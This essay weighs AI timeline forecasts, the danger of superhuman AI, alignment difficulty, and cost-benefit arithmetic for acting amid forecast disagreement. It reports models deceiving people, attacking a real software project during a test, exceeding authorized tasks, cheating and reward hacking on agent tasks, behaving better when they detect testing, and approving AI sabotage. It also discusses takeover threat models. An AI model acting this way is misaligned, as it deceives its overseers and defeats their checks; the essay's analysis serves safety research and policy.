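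Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is later than the AI Futures Project's and allows a few years for delays from bottlenecks. This is a reasonable middle position because companies are still building data centers, so the supply of chips can grow over several years. An intelligence explosion that a chip shortage prevents in 2027 could still begin in 2029.

Evidence from inside companies also gives some reason to doubt the fastest forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that AI completes in practice at OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends imply. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. For OpenAI, a benchmark-based estimate of 40 hours would therefore correspond to real tasks of a little over an hour.

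This gap alone does not show that AI is improving slowly, because real tasks could be harder by a constant amount. Naam's finding about growth counts more against the early forecasts. Between June and October, the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmarks or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. The data cover only four months, but they come from the kind of work that AI would have to take over.

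### What to watch in 2027

Several measurements could separate these views within a year.

| Measurement | Result that would favor an explosion | Result that would favor slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, with unreleased models | Scores rise faster and faster | Scores keep to the straight line they have followed since late 2025 |
| The same comparison for all developers | The pace rises well above 1.4 times the old one | The pace stays near 1.4 |
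| OpenAI's pretraining loss | It keeps falling at least as fast as in 2026 | It returns toward the old rate after OpenAI has caught up |
| Computing power for experiments | Research speeds up although chips for experiments grow no faster | Research speeds up only where companies add chips |
| Length of real tasks inside companies | It catches up with benchmark trends | It falls further behind |
| Work that is hard to grade | AI improves at it soon after improving at research | AI improves mainly at mathematics and code |

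The change in pace on Anthropic's index is probably the best of these tests, because a feedback loop should keep making the line steeper, while a late gain from reasoning models should not. The AI Futures Project's forecast can also be checked early. If AI's contribution went from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November, it should be well above 2 by the summer of 2027. A figure still near 1.7 would be strong evidence against automation that year.

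Some of these tests will be hard to run. Benchmarks stop being informative when models get nearly everything right, and METR already describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Companies also hold most of the data. They could publish how they divide chips between experiments and training, or let METR publish it, without revealing the methods that make their models better. Outsiders can see that Anthropic has sped up but can't tell how much of the speedup is due to AI, which largely determines whether the 2027 forecasts are right.

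## Whether superhuman AI would be dangerous and whether work now would help

Even if superhuman AI arrives soon, it is urgent only if the outcome could be bad and people can do something now to improve it. The evidence from 2026 makes the danger harder to dismiss, because leading models seriously misbehaved despite their makers' efforts. It also suggests that companies can reduce misbehavior in existing systems. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether either finding applies to systems far more capable than people.

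### The argument that danger is the default

In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that superintelligence would be dangerous unless somebody found a way to make it safe. Their argument has four main steps:

1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
2. Superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
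4. Superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

AI's progress in games supports the first step. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest Go professionals to never losing one to the best. The second step is plausible because companies want systems that can carry out long projects, which requires planning. Irving told 80,000 Hours that planning largely consists of choosing useful intermediate goals, and gathering resources is useful for almost any plan.

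The third step is the most controversial. The pseudonymous writer joshc (2025) summarizes the reasoning behind it in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* before criticizing it. Developers can reward a model only for what it does in situations they can set up and judge. A system that later controlled military technology would have options that never came up in training. It might replace people with puppets that told it how helpful it was, and no reward in training would have taught it not to.

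This shows that training could fail, but not that it almost certainly will. In joshc's view, the argument is compatible with a probability of AI takeover anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. Even someone who gives each of the four steps a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about 66 percent (0.9⁴). That is still alarming, but far from the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express.

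The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025). He argues that an AI with very strange motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, just as an accountant who cares only about her hobbies can keep honest books. But more situations matter as a system gains power. An accountant's motives become much more important if she can empty the company's accounts without anyone noticing.

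Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, offers a third reason for optimism. He argues that companies will mostly train models on tasks that take a week or perhaps a month, and that models won't learn to attempt to take over the world because doing so isn't a useful strategy in that time. Irving thinks this is completely wrong because it confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A system could write a plan in a week and then carry it out in steps that each take less than a week. People build bridges this way, over years, although few of the individual jobs last that long.

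People could also lose control of AI without everyone dying. In a comment on joshc's post, Vladimir Nesov gave a 95 percent chance of AI takeover if somebody creates superintelligence soon, but only a 10 to 30 percent chance that a takeover would kill everyone. Together these figures imply a 10 to 29 percent chance of extinction. Nesov still considers a takeover bad even if people survive, because they would permanently lose almost all of what the future could offer.

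### How hard alignment is

Yudkowsky and Irving debated the difficulty of alignment for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said near the start that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors," and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

Irving thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies, but he also thinks the alignment problem might turn out to be fairly shallow. Alignment research is at most about 25 years old, and few people have worked on its theory. Some important definitions may still be missing, and a good mathematician might find them in six months or a year. Irving is pessimistic mainly because he thinks time is short.

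If Yudkowsky is right, more research at today's institutions will not make superintelligence safe, so the useful work is to prevent anyone from building it. If Irving is right, research and a slowdown both help, and each makes the other more valuable. Irving has a professional interest in this answer, because he is chief scientist of Resolution, a new organization that does such research and was recruiting at the time. He says he doesn't know which approach will succeed, so Resolution is trying several.

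Much depends on how precise alignment has to be. In the hopeful case, which Irving calls a "basin of attraction," a model that starts close enough to good behavior would help supervise its own further training and so move closer still. There may also be bad basins, which would draw a model toward bad behavior, and some training methods may have no good basin. Irving thinks developers will fail if they must hit a precise target.

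### Whether good conduct now predicts good conduct later

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed in their November conversation about how dangerous superhuman AI would be. Patel describes current AI systems as "pretty nice" by and large, and says an important crux is how much that matters once AI systems far exceed people in numbers and mental ability. Kokotajlo expects misaligned AI to take control unless companies slow down substantially, so he evidently doesn't find current systems' behavior very reassuring. Erdil is less worried, though part of their disagreement is about timing.

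In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned." If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably pick Claude. But he remains very worried about future models. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

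Irving recalls that he and Dario Amodei sketched this dispute on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, before today's chatbots. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behavior would keep behaving well as it grew, while Irving already expected a sharp change once models passed human level.

Some evidence supports Amodei's view. Models learn from human writing, in which traits tend to come in groups, so training one trait can change others. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began praising dictators. OpenAI has reported that training on good behavior in some areas improved behavior in others. Good character might therefore be easier to teach than a long list of separate rules. But the same effect means that a small mistake in training could spoil much more than the behavior it directly affects.

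It is also unclear what counts as "nice" on larger questions, such as what the long-term future should look like. Gundlach (2026) asked models about this in a small test, *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* The models generally rejected bargains with rogue AI systems, but they were fairly comfortable with digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even when people had not chosen it. Some also approved of sabotage by AI systems to stop a perceived threat from other AI. The results are tentative because the test took about two weeks and cost less than $20 to run, but they suggest that a model can be polite and helpful in daily use and still favor a future that most people would reject.

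### What the incidents and tests of 2026 can show

The most troubling evidence comes from a July test that went wrong, which the UK AI Security Institute describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project and deceived people in the process, but that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

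This gap between what the model said and what it did weakens one common argument for optimism. joshc had been reassured partly because Claude answered questions about difficult ethical dilemmas as a trustworthy person would. The July incident suggests that such answers are poor evidence of how a model will act while pursuing a task. However, the institute had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking, so the incident does not show how the model behaves for ordinary customers.

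The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that developers can correct this behavior. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement could be limited to tests. According to *Media Monitor*, Irving thinks the latest and most capable models increasingly conceal their thoughts.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for both sides. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. An optimist can point out that the tests caught the problem and led OpenAI to cancel a planned release. A pessimist can reply that one of the world's leading companies tried to make a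 better-behaved model and produced one that was too deceptive to release.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, did best in a comparison that the security company Gray Swan published in December. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) records how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
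| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

More capable models don't always cheat more, since two of the strongest public models cheated least. Rates vary so widely among models that developers' choices probably matter a great deal. But even a low rate can produce many failures. If GPT-6.2 Astra were given a million tasks like these every day, it would cheat on about 8,000 of them.

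None of these results measures the behavior of a system that could actually take over. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 0.3 percent, but only in situations like those tested. A test in which the model has no realistic chance of seizing power can't directly show what it would do if it had one.

Good conduct in current models is still some evidence that superhuman AI would behave well. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that good conduct will or won't carry over to superhuman AI. She thinks current models had a 90 percent chance of behaving mostly well if it will, and a 60 percent chance even if it won't, because companies train hard for good conduct in either case. Seeing mostly good conduct should then raise her confidence that it will carry over from 50 to 60 percent. The incidents of 2026 should reverse some of that modest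 increase.

Bad conduct by current models is better evidence about developers' methods than about future systems. Irving notes that companies have tried hard to stop "reward hacking," in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, and their released models still do it. If today's methods can't reliably remove a fault that people can see, there is little reason to trust them with faults that people can't see. This doesn't show that superhuman AI will be hostile. Better methods may arrive first, and a system that cheats on programming tasks does not necessarily want power.

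### Harms that do not need misaligned AI

Superhuman AI could also be dangerous because it does exactly what somebody wants. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some could refuse. An obedient AI workforce would remove much of that protection. Alignment in the narrow sense of making AI follow its owner's instructions would not help, and could make it easier to seize power.

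A small group might also cause a disaster for reasons it considers moral. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) argues that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to bring it about. This is a serious accusation, and showing that anyone would act this way would take good evidence about particular people. But people have expressed the underlying idea. In explaining why few humans could be trusted with unlimited power, joshc recalls a seemingly kind college friend who said he would kill everyone alive if he could replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

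One of Irving's examples from American politics is Robert Moses, a clever New York official who gained power without breaking the rules. Moses drafted state laws with clauses that gave him powers nobody noticed until the legislature had passed them. Irving thinks the trick would have failed if an equally clever opponent had read every bill. He was explaining how AI systems might monitor one another, but the example also applies to people who use AI. If only one faction has the best systems, it can find such tricks much faster than anyone else can spot them.

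People could lose influence even if no one seized power. Irving argues that market forces alone would give people no secure place, because machines could trade with one another. He is disputing a common assumption among economists that the economy will continue to serve people because people are its customers. He expects that governments will need to regulate markets indefinitely and that AI systems will need to care enough about people to leave them real resources.

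Technical alignment research does little by itself to reduce these dangers. Addressing them calls for rules on who may command powerful AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think work on those rules should start now.

### Whether today's methods will carry over

The most optimistic view is that today's training methods may already be enough to get started. As joshc points out, models trained to follow instructions on a narrow task, such as answering questions in English, also follow instructions about programming or in other languages. The model has already learned the concept of following instructions from human text, so a little training has a broad effect.

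Defenders of the danger argument often compare AI training to evolution. Evolution shaped people to have children, but people invented contraception as soon as they could. joshc considers this a weak analogy because most people still want children, usually their own. But birth rates have fallen far below what evolution favored, and a superintelligence that cared about people only as much as people care about having children might still do them great harm.

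Irving noticed his Go game getting worse after he had played too many weak players. Similarly, a program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. A model trained to satisfy human judges could likewise learn to satisfy them instead of doing good work, and the difference would matter most when its work became too complicated for them to check. Vaniver, a commenter on joshc's post, recalls an early case in which human graders rewarded a simulated hand that only appeared to be holding a ball. Vaniver fears the same will happen with arguments about whether an alignment plan works.

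Training can also have side effects. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that training models to be consistent could make their written reasoning harder to follow, Irving says. Lighter training avoided the problem, which is encouraging because it shows that current research can find better methods. But companies train their most capable models very heavily, so a technique that works only with light training may not work on those models.

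### Whether later AI will do the work better

Another reason for optimism is that people may not need to solve the whole problem themselves. In joshc's example, 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers each work ten times faster than a person, so together they would do 25,000 years of work in three months. However, each copy would experience only two and a half years, so research that has to happen in sequence would advance by much less than 25,000 years.

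These AI researchers would work toward an aligned superintelligence in steps. Each would build a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust, so no system would have to supervise one vastly smarter than itself. An AI that can do 12-month research projects might train one that can handle 24-month projects, for example by testing it on historical forecasting questions whose answers only the trainer knows.

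Each generation in such a chain must be very reliable. If each has a 95 percent chance of producing a trustworthy successor, ten generations in a row succeed only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent, they succeed about 90 percent of the time. The odds would be better if each generation corrected its predecessor's mistakes, as joshc hopes, and worse if the mistakes built up unnoticed. Vaniver objects that the plan assumes trustworthy AI researchers at the start, which is part of what it is meant to achieve. joshc's second version requires only AI that follows instructions on hard research tasks, but joshc concedes that models might already be misaligned by the time they can do such work.

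Irving thinks automation will help capabilities more than alignment because developers can notice capability failures and try again, but they might not get a second attempt after building a misaligned superintelligence. When DeepMind was developing AlphaGo, a version sometimes reached an apparently superhuman level against copies of itself and then lost badly to a person. The team noticed, changed something and tried again. Developers also find out when a model is weaker than expected, because its users are disappointed.

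He illustrates this with a 20 percent chance of each kind of failure in every generation. Over five generations, a company should expect to lose about one generation to weak models, which is merely annoying. But the chance of at least one alignment failure is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵), and a single such failure could be permanent.

Some people hope that AI systems would see the danger themselves and slow down, since they might refuse to build successors they couldn't align. *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, 2026) treats this as possible but not reliable. AI systems may tolerate a wider range of values in their successors than people would, or find alignment easier for other reasons. If so, they could continue improving themselves even though people had never solved the problem. Their ability to pass on their goals would help people only if those goals were already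 good.

Christiano's view falls between these positions. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working. Several approaches together could do better than any one alone. If three methods each had an independent 40 percent chance of working, there would be about a 78 percent chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.6³). But their chances are probably not independent, because most current methods rely on people or models judging work they can't fully check, so one weakness could make them all fail.

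Alignment work done now is therefore useful even if AI eventually does most of the research. People will have to make the first AI systems that do this research trustworthy, and be able to tell whether they are, using methods that exist at the time. Leaving the rest to AI makes this early work more important. It also suggests that some work can wait, such as developing detailed methods for supervising systems many generations away.

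### What would count as progress

Lower cheating rates are welcome but not enough, because a model could achieve them by recognizing tests. The evidence would be better if models behaved just as well when they had no sign of being tested. It would be stronger still if researchers correctly predicted, over several generations, which faults a new model would have and which training method would prevent them, because that would show some understanding of how behavior changes as models improve.

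Irving wants to study superintelligence before it exists, using small experiments and mathematics. Current models can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops, while people can debate for hours. Experiments with AI debate today therefore can't show how it would work between superhuman systems. Researchers could model such a debate mathematically and try to prove that honest arguments would win. No method that companies now use has such a proof, even in a simplified setting.

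He also proposes training a small model many times from different points and saving perhaps 1,000 versions along the way. Researchers could use these versions to map where training branches toward good or bad behavior, and then look for early signs that a model was about to take a bad branch. Mathematics is promising for quick progress because AI is already good at it and a computer can check proofs. However, a proof about a simplified model is only as useful as the simplification, and nobody yet knows how to represent a real company's training process in a few equations.

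Proof that a popular method fails would also count as progress. Irving points out that in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, some of the most famous results show why whole families of techniques cannot solve a problem. A similar result in alignment could save researchers years of wasted effort. It could also give companies and governments a more specific reason to slow down than a general estimate that the danger is high.

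## How disagreement about timing bears on the decision to act

How much a disagreement about timing matters depends partly on the cost of acting. Someone who thinks early arrival very unlikely may still find a cheap measure worthwhile, but an expensive one may make sense only to someone who thinks early arrival probable. Fairly simple arithmetic shows when a disagreement about dates should change a decision.

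### Break-even probability

A measure's break-even probability is its cost divided by the harm it would avert if superintelligence arrived in the period when the measure helps. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would avert $100 billion of harm if superintelligence arrived in the next three years. Its break-even probability is 1 percent, so it is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of arrival in those years is higher than 1 percent.

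Suppose three forecasters disagree about the chance that superintelligence will arrive between 2027 and 2029. The early forecaster puts it at 50 percent, the middle forecaster at 15 percent and the late forecaster at 3 percent. They consider three measures, each of which would avert $100 billion of harm if superintelligence arrived in those years.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Early forecaster (50%) | Middle forecaster (15%) | Late forecaster (3%) |
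|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | Backs it | Backs it | Backs it |
| $10 billion | 10% | Backs it | Backs it | Opposes it |
| $30 billion | 30% | Backs it | Opposes it | Opposes it |

Two forecasters disagree about a measure when its break-even probability falls between their forecasts, however far apart the forecasts are. The early and middle forecasters are 35 percentage points apart and the middle and late forecasters only 12, but each pair disagrees about one measure.

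The example assumes that the three forecasters disagree only about the date. But the harm a measure would avert also depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause a disaster, how bad the disaster would be and how much the measure would help. If the middle forecaster thought disaster half as likely as the others did, her break-even probability for the $10 billion measure would rise to 20 percent, and she would oppose it for a reason unrelated to timing.

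The example also assumes that the measure does not change the date of arrival and that people care only about the average result. Someone who would pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes, as people do when they buy insurance, should accept a lower break-even probability.

Cost has to include whatever else the money could have done, which is how the argument about present harms enters the calculation. If the $10 billion could prevent $40 billion of harm from faulty medical software, spending it to guard against superintelligence costs $40 billion, and the break-even probability is 40 percent. Some costs are easy to overlook. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, points out that premature regulation can favor large companies over start-ups and hold back defensive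 uses of AI. It can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result.

Benefits that don't depend on superintelligence lower the break-even probability. If the $10 billion measure would also prevent $8 billion of ordinary hacking, its net cost is $2 billion, its break-even probability is 2 percent, and all three forecasters should back it. If the ordinary benefits exceed the cost, the measure is worth taking whatever the forecast. Sarma and colleagues put government expertise in AI, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination in roughly this category. By contrast, strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI advances quickly, and a wait-and-see approach to helping workers adjust makes sense only if it doesn't.

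### Lead time and the cost of delay

A six-year research program that starts in January 2027 will finish in January 2033. If it starts three years later, it will finish in January 2036. The delay does harm only if superintelligence arrives between those two dates, because with either start date the research would be too late for an earlier arrival and ready for a later one.

Suppose the three forecasters extend their forecasts as follows.

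| Arrival of superintelligence | Early forecaster | Middle forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 50% | 15% | 3% |
| 2030–2032 | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| 2033–2035 | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| After 2035, or never | 15% | 55% | 85% |

The middle forecaster has the most to lose from delaying the research, because she thinks there is a 15 percent chance that superintelligence will arrive in 2033–2035. The early forecaster puts that chance at only 10 percent, since she thinks superintelligence will probably have arrived before then. But a three-year delay to a measure that companies can put in place within days matters if superintelligence arrives in 2027–2029. The early forecaster gives that a 50 percent chance, so she has by far the strongest reason to want such a measure adopted quickly.

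A very early date can therefore weaken the case for slow research and strengthen the case for quick measures. It also strengthens the case for slowing AI down. The early forecaster gives research begun now only a 25 percent chance of being ready in time. If a slowdown delayed every arrival date by three years, the research would also be ready for the cases she now places in 2030–2032, and that chance would double to 50 percent. For the middle forecaster it would rise from 70 to 85 percent, and for the late forecaster from 92 to 97 percent.

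Slow projects can still be worthwhile for people who expect AI to transform the world fairly soon. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world within that time, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have if he were sure of having enough time.

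The early forecaster in the example would have to discount a six-year project much more heavily, to 25 percent of its value, so the project would need to do four times as much good as a quick one to be the better choice. Some projects may meet that demanding standard. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that a slow project that would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good can easily remain the better choice after a 50 percent discount. His examples include international treaties and new institutions.

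### What kind of work to do first

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) starts from what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one part of AI safety may discover that another part mattered more, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. This is a reason to leave specific research until later.

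Other kinds of work are better done early. A mistaken strategy is easier to correct before many people have followed it. Training is useful for more years if it comes at the start of a career, and an hour spent recruiting people now might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence because each step depends on the one before, so hiring more researchers at the last minute won't help much. Ord was unsure how many years ahead such research needs to start.

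In 2014 Ord thought it quite plausible that nearsightedness made specific research worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on growth or strategy could be worth ten times as much if done early. He recommended more of that work over the next decade, then a greater focus on specific research. But he relied on the poll by Müller and Bostrom, which suggested that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

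That decade is over. By Ord's reasoning, someone who expects superintelligence within three years should now do mostly direct work, because there is little time for recruitment to produce results and today's AI systems make it much easier to see what needs fixing. Someone who expects it in thirty years still has good reason to train people and build institutions.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued for concentrating on the early arrival of superintelligence even if it is unlikely. Many people will have a chance to prepare for superintelligence that arrives in 2060, but only people working now can prepare for it if it arrives in the next few years. Extra work usually does less good when others have already done a lot. If nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work might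 add about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of research would then do ten times as much good on a problem that will get 100 years of work in all as on one that will get 1,000.

He compared work on AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now, using the median guesses of a few colleagues. They thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the later case would eventually receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these figures (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) gives 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, although later arrival was more than four times as likely.

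Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that present work attracts more work in the future, which favors the later case because the extra work has longer to grow. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already received, and his colleagues' median guess was that the later case had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so under this model work on later arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier arrival.

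The models are deliberately biased in opposite directions, and Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between them. The results also depend on his uncertain guesses. The five estimates of how much more work the later case would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and using the lowest makes the first model also favor work aimed at later arrival. The safest conclusion is that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, so a very good project of either kind will often beat an average project of the other.

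The balance of effort has changed since 2015. Ord thinks governments still do far too little to prepare for early arrival, but that AI safety specialists may now be doing too much of this compared with slower work. If he is right, Cotton-Barratt's argument implies that a government should probably put its next million dollars into preparing for arrival within the next few years, while a foundation that already funds many urgent projects might do more good by funding a ten-year project.

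### What people can learn by waiting

Waiting is risky, but it gives people better evidence. If the early forecaster adopts the $30 billion measure now, the average gain is $20 billion, because the money buys a 50 percent chance of averting $100 billion of harm.

She could instead wait until the end of 2027. Suppose she thinks superintelligence has a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and a 35 percent chance of arriving in 2028 or 2029. Suppose also that by the end of 2027 she will know for certain from the evidence whether it will arrive in the next two years, and that the measure would still work if it began then. If she waits, she has a 15 percent chance of being too late. But she would pay for the measure only if she needed it, so her average gain would be $24.5 billion (0.35 × $70 billion). Even someone who sees a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within three years could then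 do better by waiting.

The result depends heavily on how often the evidence would give warning when superintelligence was coming. Waiting is the better choice only if it would do so in at least 82 percent of those cases. At 70 percent, the average gain from waiting would fall to about $17 billion, and she should act now.

The other two forecasters would not take the measure now, but both could support preparing it and using it if the evidence changes. If the middle forecaster puts the chance of arrival in 2028 or 2029 at 11 percent, she would gain $7.7 billion on average by acting on perfect evidence. If the late forecaster puts it at 2 percent, she would gain $1.4 billion on average. The main advantage of a measure triggered by agreed evidence is that people who expect very different dates can support it without first settling their disagreement.

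Forecasters may still disagree about how strict the trigger for action should be, because false alarms cost money. A 5 percent chance of a false alarm would wipe out the late forecaster's gain, while the middle forecaster could accept a chance of about 30 percent. People who expect superintelligence later should want stronger evidence before anyone acts.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers. One is AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help. The other, much like MacAskill and Moorhouse's, is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They want these events to prompt governments to reconsider their plans, not to set off an automatic response. They are skeptical of automatic "trip wires" because policy hardly changed when AI passed professional exams and beat benchmarks that were meant to last for years. However, nobody had agreed beforehand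 what to do when AI passed those exams. A government that promises only to reconsider its plans can also easily keep that promise without changing them.

The right evidence to act on also depends on the danger. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should be taken before a model's release, in response to what it can do, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for workers can be given in response to actual job losses, but governments would have to set up retraining programs and fund better unemployment insurance beforehand, because both take years.

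### How to combine forecasts

An official with no strong view of her own may want to combine the three forecasts into one probability. The simplest way is to take the mean, which is about 23 percent. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 1 for the early forecaster, about 0.18 for the middle one and about 0.03 for the late one. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives odds of about 0.18, or a probability of about 15 percent.

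The choice of method makes no difference for the three measures in the example. Both averages are between 10 and 30 percent, so the official should take the two cheaper measures and reject the most expensive one. The method would matter only for a measure with a break-even probability between 15 and 23 percent.

The mean makes most sense if the forecasters rely on incompatible assumptions and the official can't tell whose are right. For example, the early forecaster might assume that AI research will soon speed itself up, while the late forecaster assumes that a shortage of chips will prevent this. If the two assumptions are equally likely, the overall probability is the mean of the probabilities that follow from them. Ord favors combining expert timelines this way.

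If each forecaster has already considered the others' arguments, the geometric mean of the odds may work better. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends it as the default, partly because it did better than the mean in two large tests on real forecasts. But those tests covered questions that have since been settled, so they may be a poor guide to an event with no close precedent.

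Each method can give one person too much influence. If the late forecaster had said 0.003 percent instead of 3 percent, the mean would fall only from 23 to 22 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 15 percent to less than 2. One overconfident skeptic could then block almost any measure. The mean, however, can be raised too much by one person whose estimate is far too high. In an example from the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, nine people correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one person says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like an excellent investment.

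The post defends the mean, partly because probabilities combined through odds may not add up to 100 percent. Suppose three people consider whether superintelligence will arrive before 2040, later or never. Each gives 50 percent to a different answer and 25 percent to each of the other two. The geometric method gives each answer about 32.5 percent, for a total of about 97 percent, although one of the three must be true. An official could rescale the results, but then the probability of arrival before 2040 would depend on how she had divided up the other possibilities.

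Neither average accounts for where the forecasters got their evidence. Suppose two people start at 50 percent and each lowers the probability to 25 percent on independent evidence. The combined evidence should lower it to 10 percent, below both forecasts. If they have read the same report, the second forecast adds almost no information. The early forecasts of November 2026, many of which drew on METR's work at Anthropic, are closer to the second case.

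The mean of the possible risks can guide a decision even when it is far from the most likely figure, though some people object to using a mean at all. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent and warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent. The mean is 5.9 percent, much higher than the most likely figure. Bates is right that the mean is a poor description of the world we probably live in. But if nobody can find out which figure is correct, a measure that is worth taking at any risk above 3 percent is still worth taking, because the mean is above 3 percent.

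### Whom to count as an expert

The choice of forecasters often matters more than the method of averaging their forecasts. AI researchers know the technology, but few have practiced forecasting, while most superforecasters have the opposite problem. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise deserves more weight. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

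The 2014 World Economic Forum commentary cited a review of more than 1,000 technology forecasts in which models and trends tended to do better than expert opinion. It warned that hardware trends are of little use for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because that also depends on breakthroughs in algorithms. Forecasters now have more direct measures of AI research, but these cover only a short period.

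A decision about a measure also needs more than one kind of expert, and asking them all for a date for the singularity would leave most of their knowledge unused. People inside AI companies are probably the best judges of how fast research is speeding up, but they have no special knowledge of how long a treaty takes to negotiate. A diplomat would know much more about that. An economist may be the right person to estimate what a pause would cost, even if she knows little about alignment.

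An official can also ask how much weight she would have to give one forecaster for her decision to change. If she weights the middle and late forecasters equally, she would have to give the early forecaster at least 51 percent of the total weight to justify the $30 billion measure, but only about 2.5 percent to justify the $10 billion measure. She could approve the cheaper measure without settling who the real experts are, as long as she gave the early forecaster at least that much weight.

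### Waiting for consensus

Some governments may prefer to wait until experts agree, but then a single sufficiently confident skeptic could block every measure. In the example, the officials would be acting on the lowest forecast, 3 percent. They would reject a measure that broke even at 4 percent, although the other two forecasters gave 15 and 50 percent.

Consensus may also come too late to be useful. Sarma and colleagues call waiting for it "not viable" because experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the question. Eight weeks of organized debate in the adversarial project barely narrowed the gap between skeptics and concerned experts. Ord compares the situation to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to her town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. The chance that it won't erupt doesn't justify carrying on as if it won't, and if she waits until experts are sure, only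 the crudest responses will be left.

The demand for consensus is more reasonable when a measure is coercive. A law that could send researchers to prison should probably have broader support than a grant for better security. But people can make the same demand of companies that build superintelligence. Ord argues that building it would be extremely hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. People therefore can't follow the advice to wait for consensus until they decide whether consensus is needed to stop development or to continue it.

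### Acting on any chance of catastrophe

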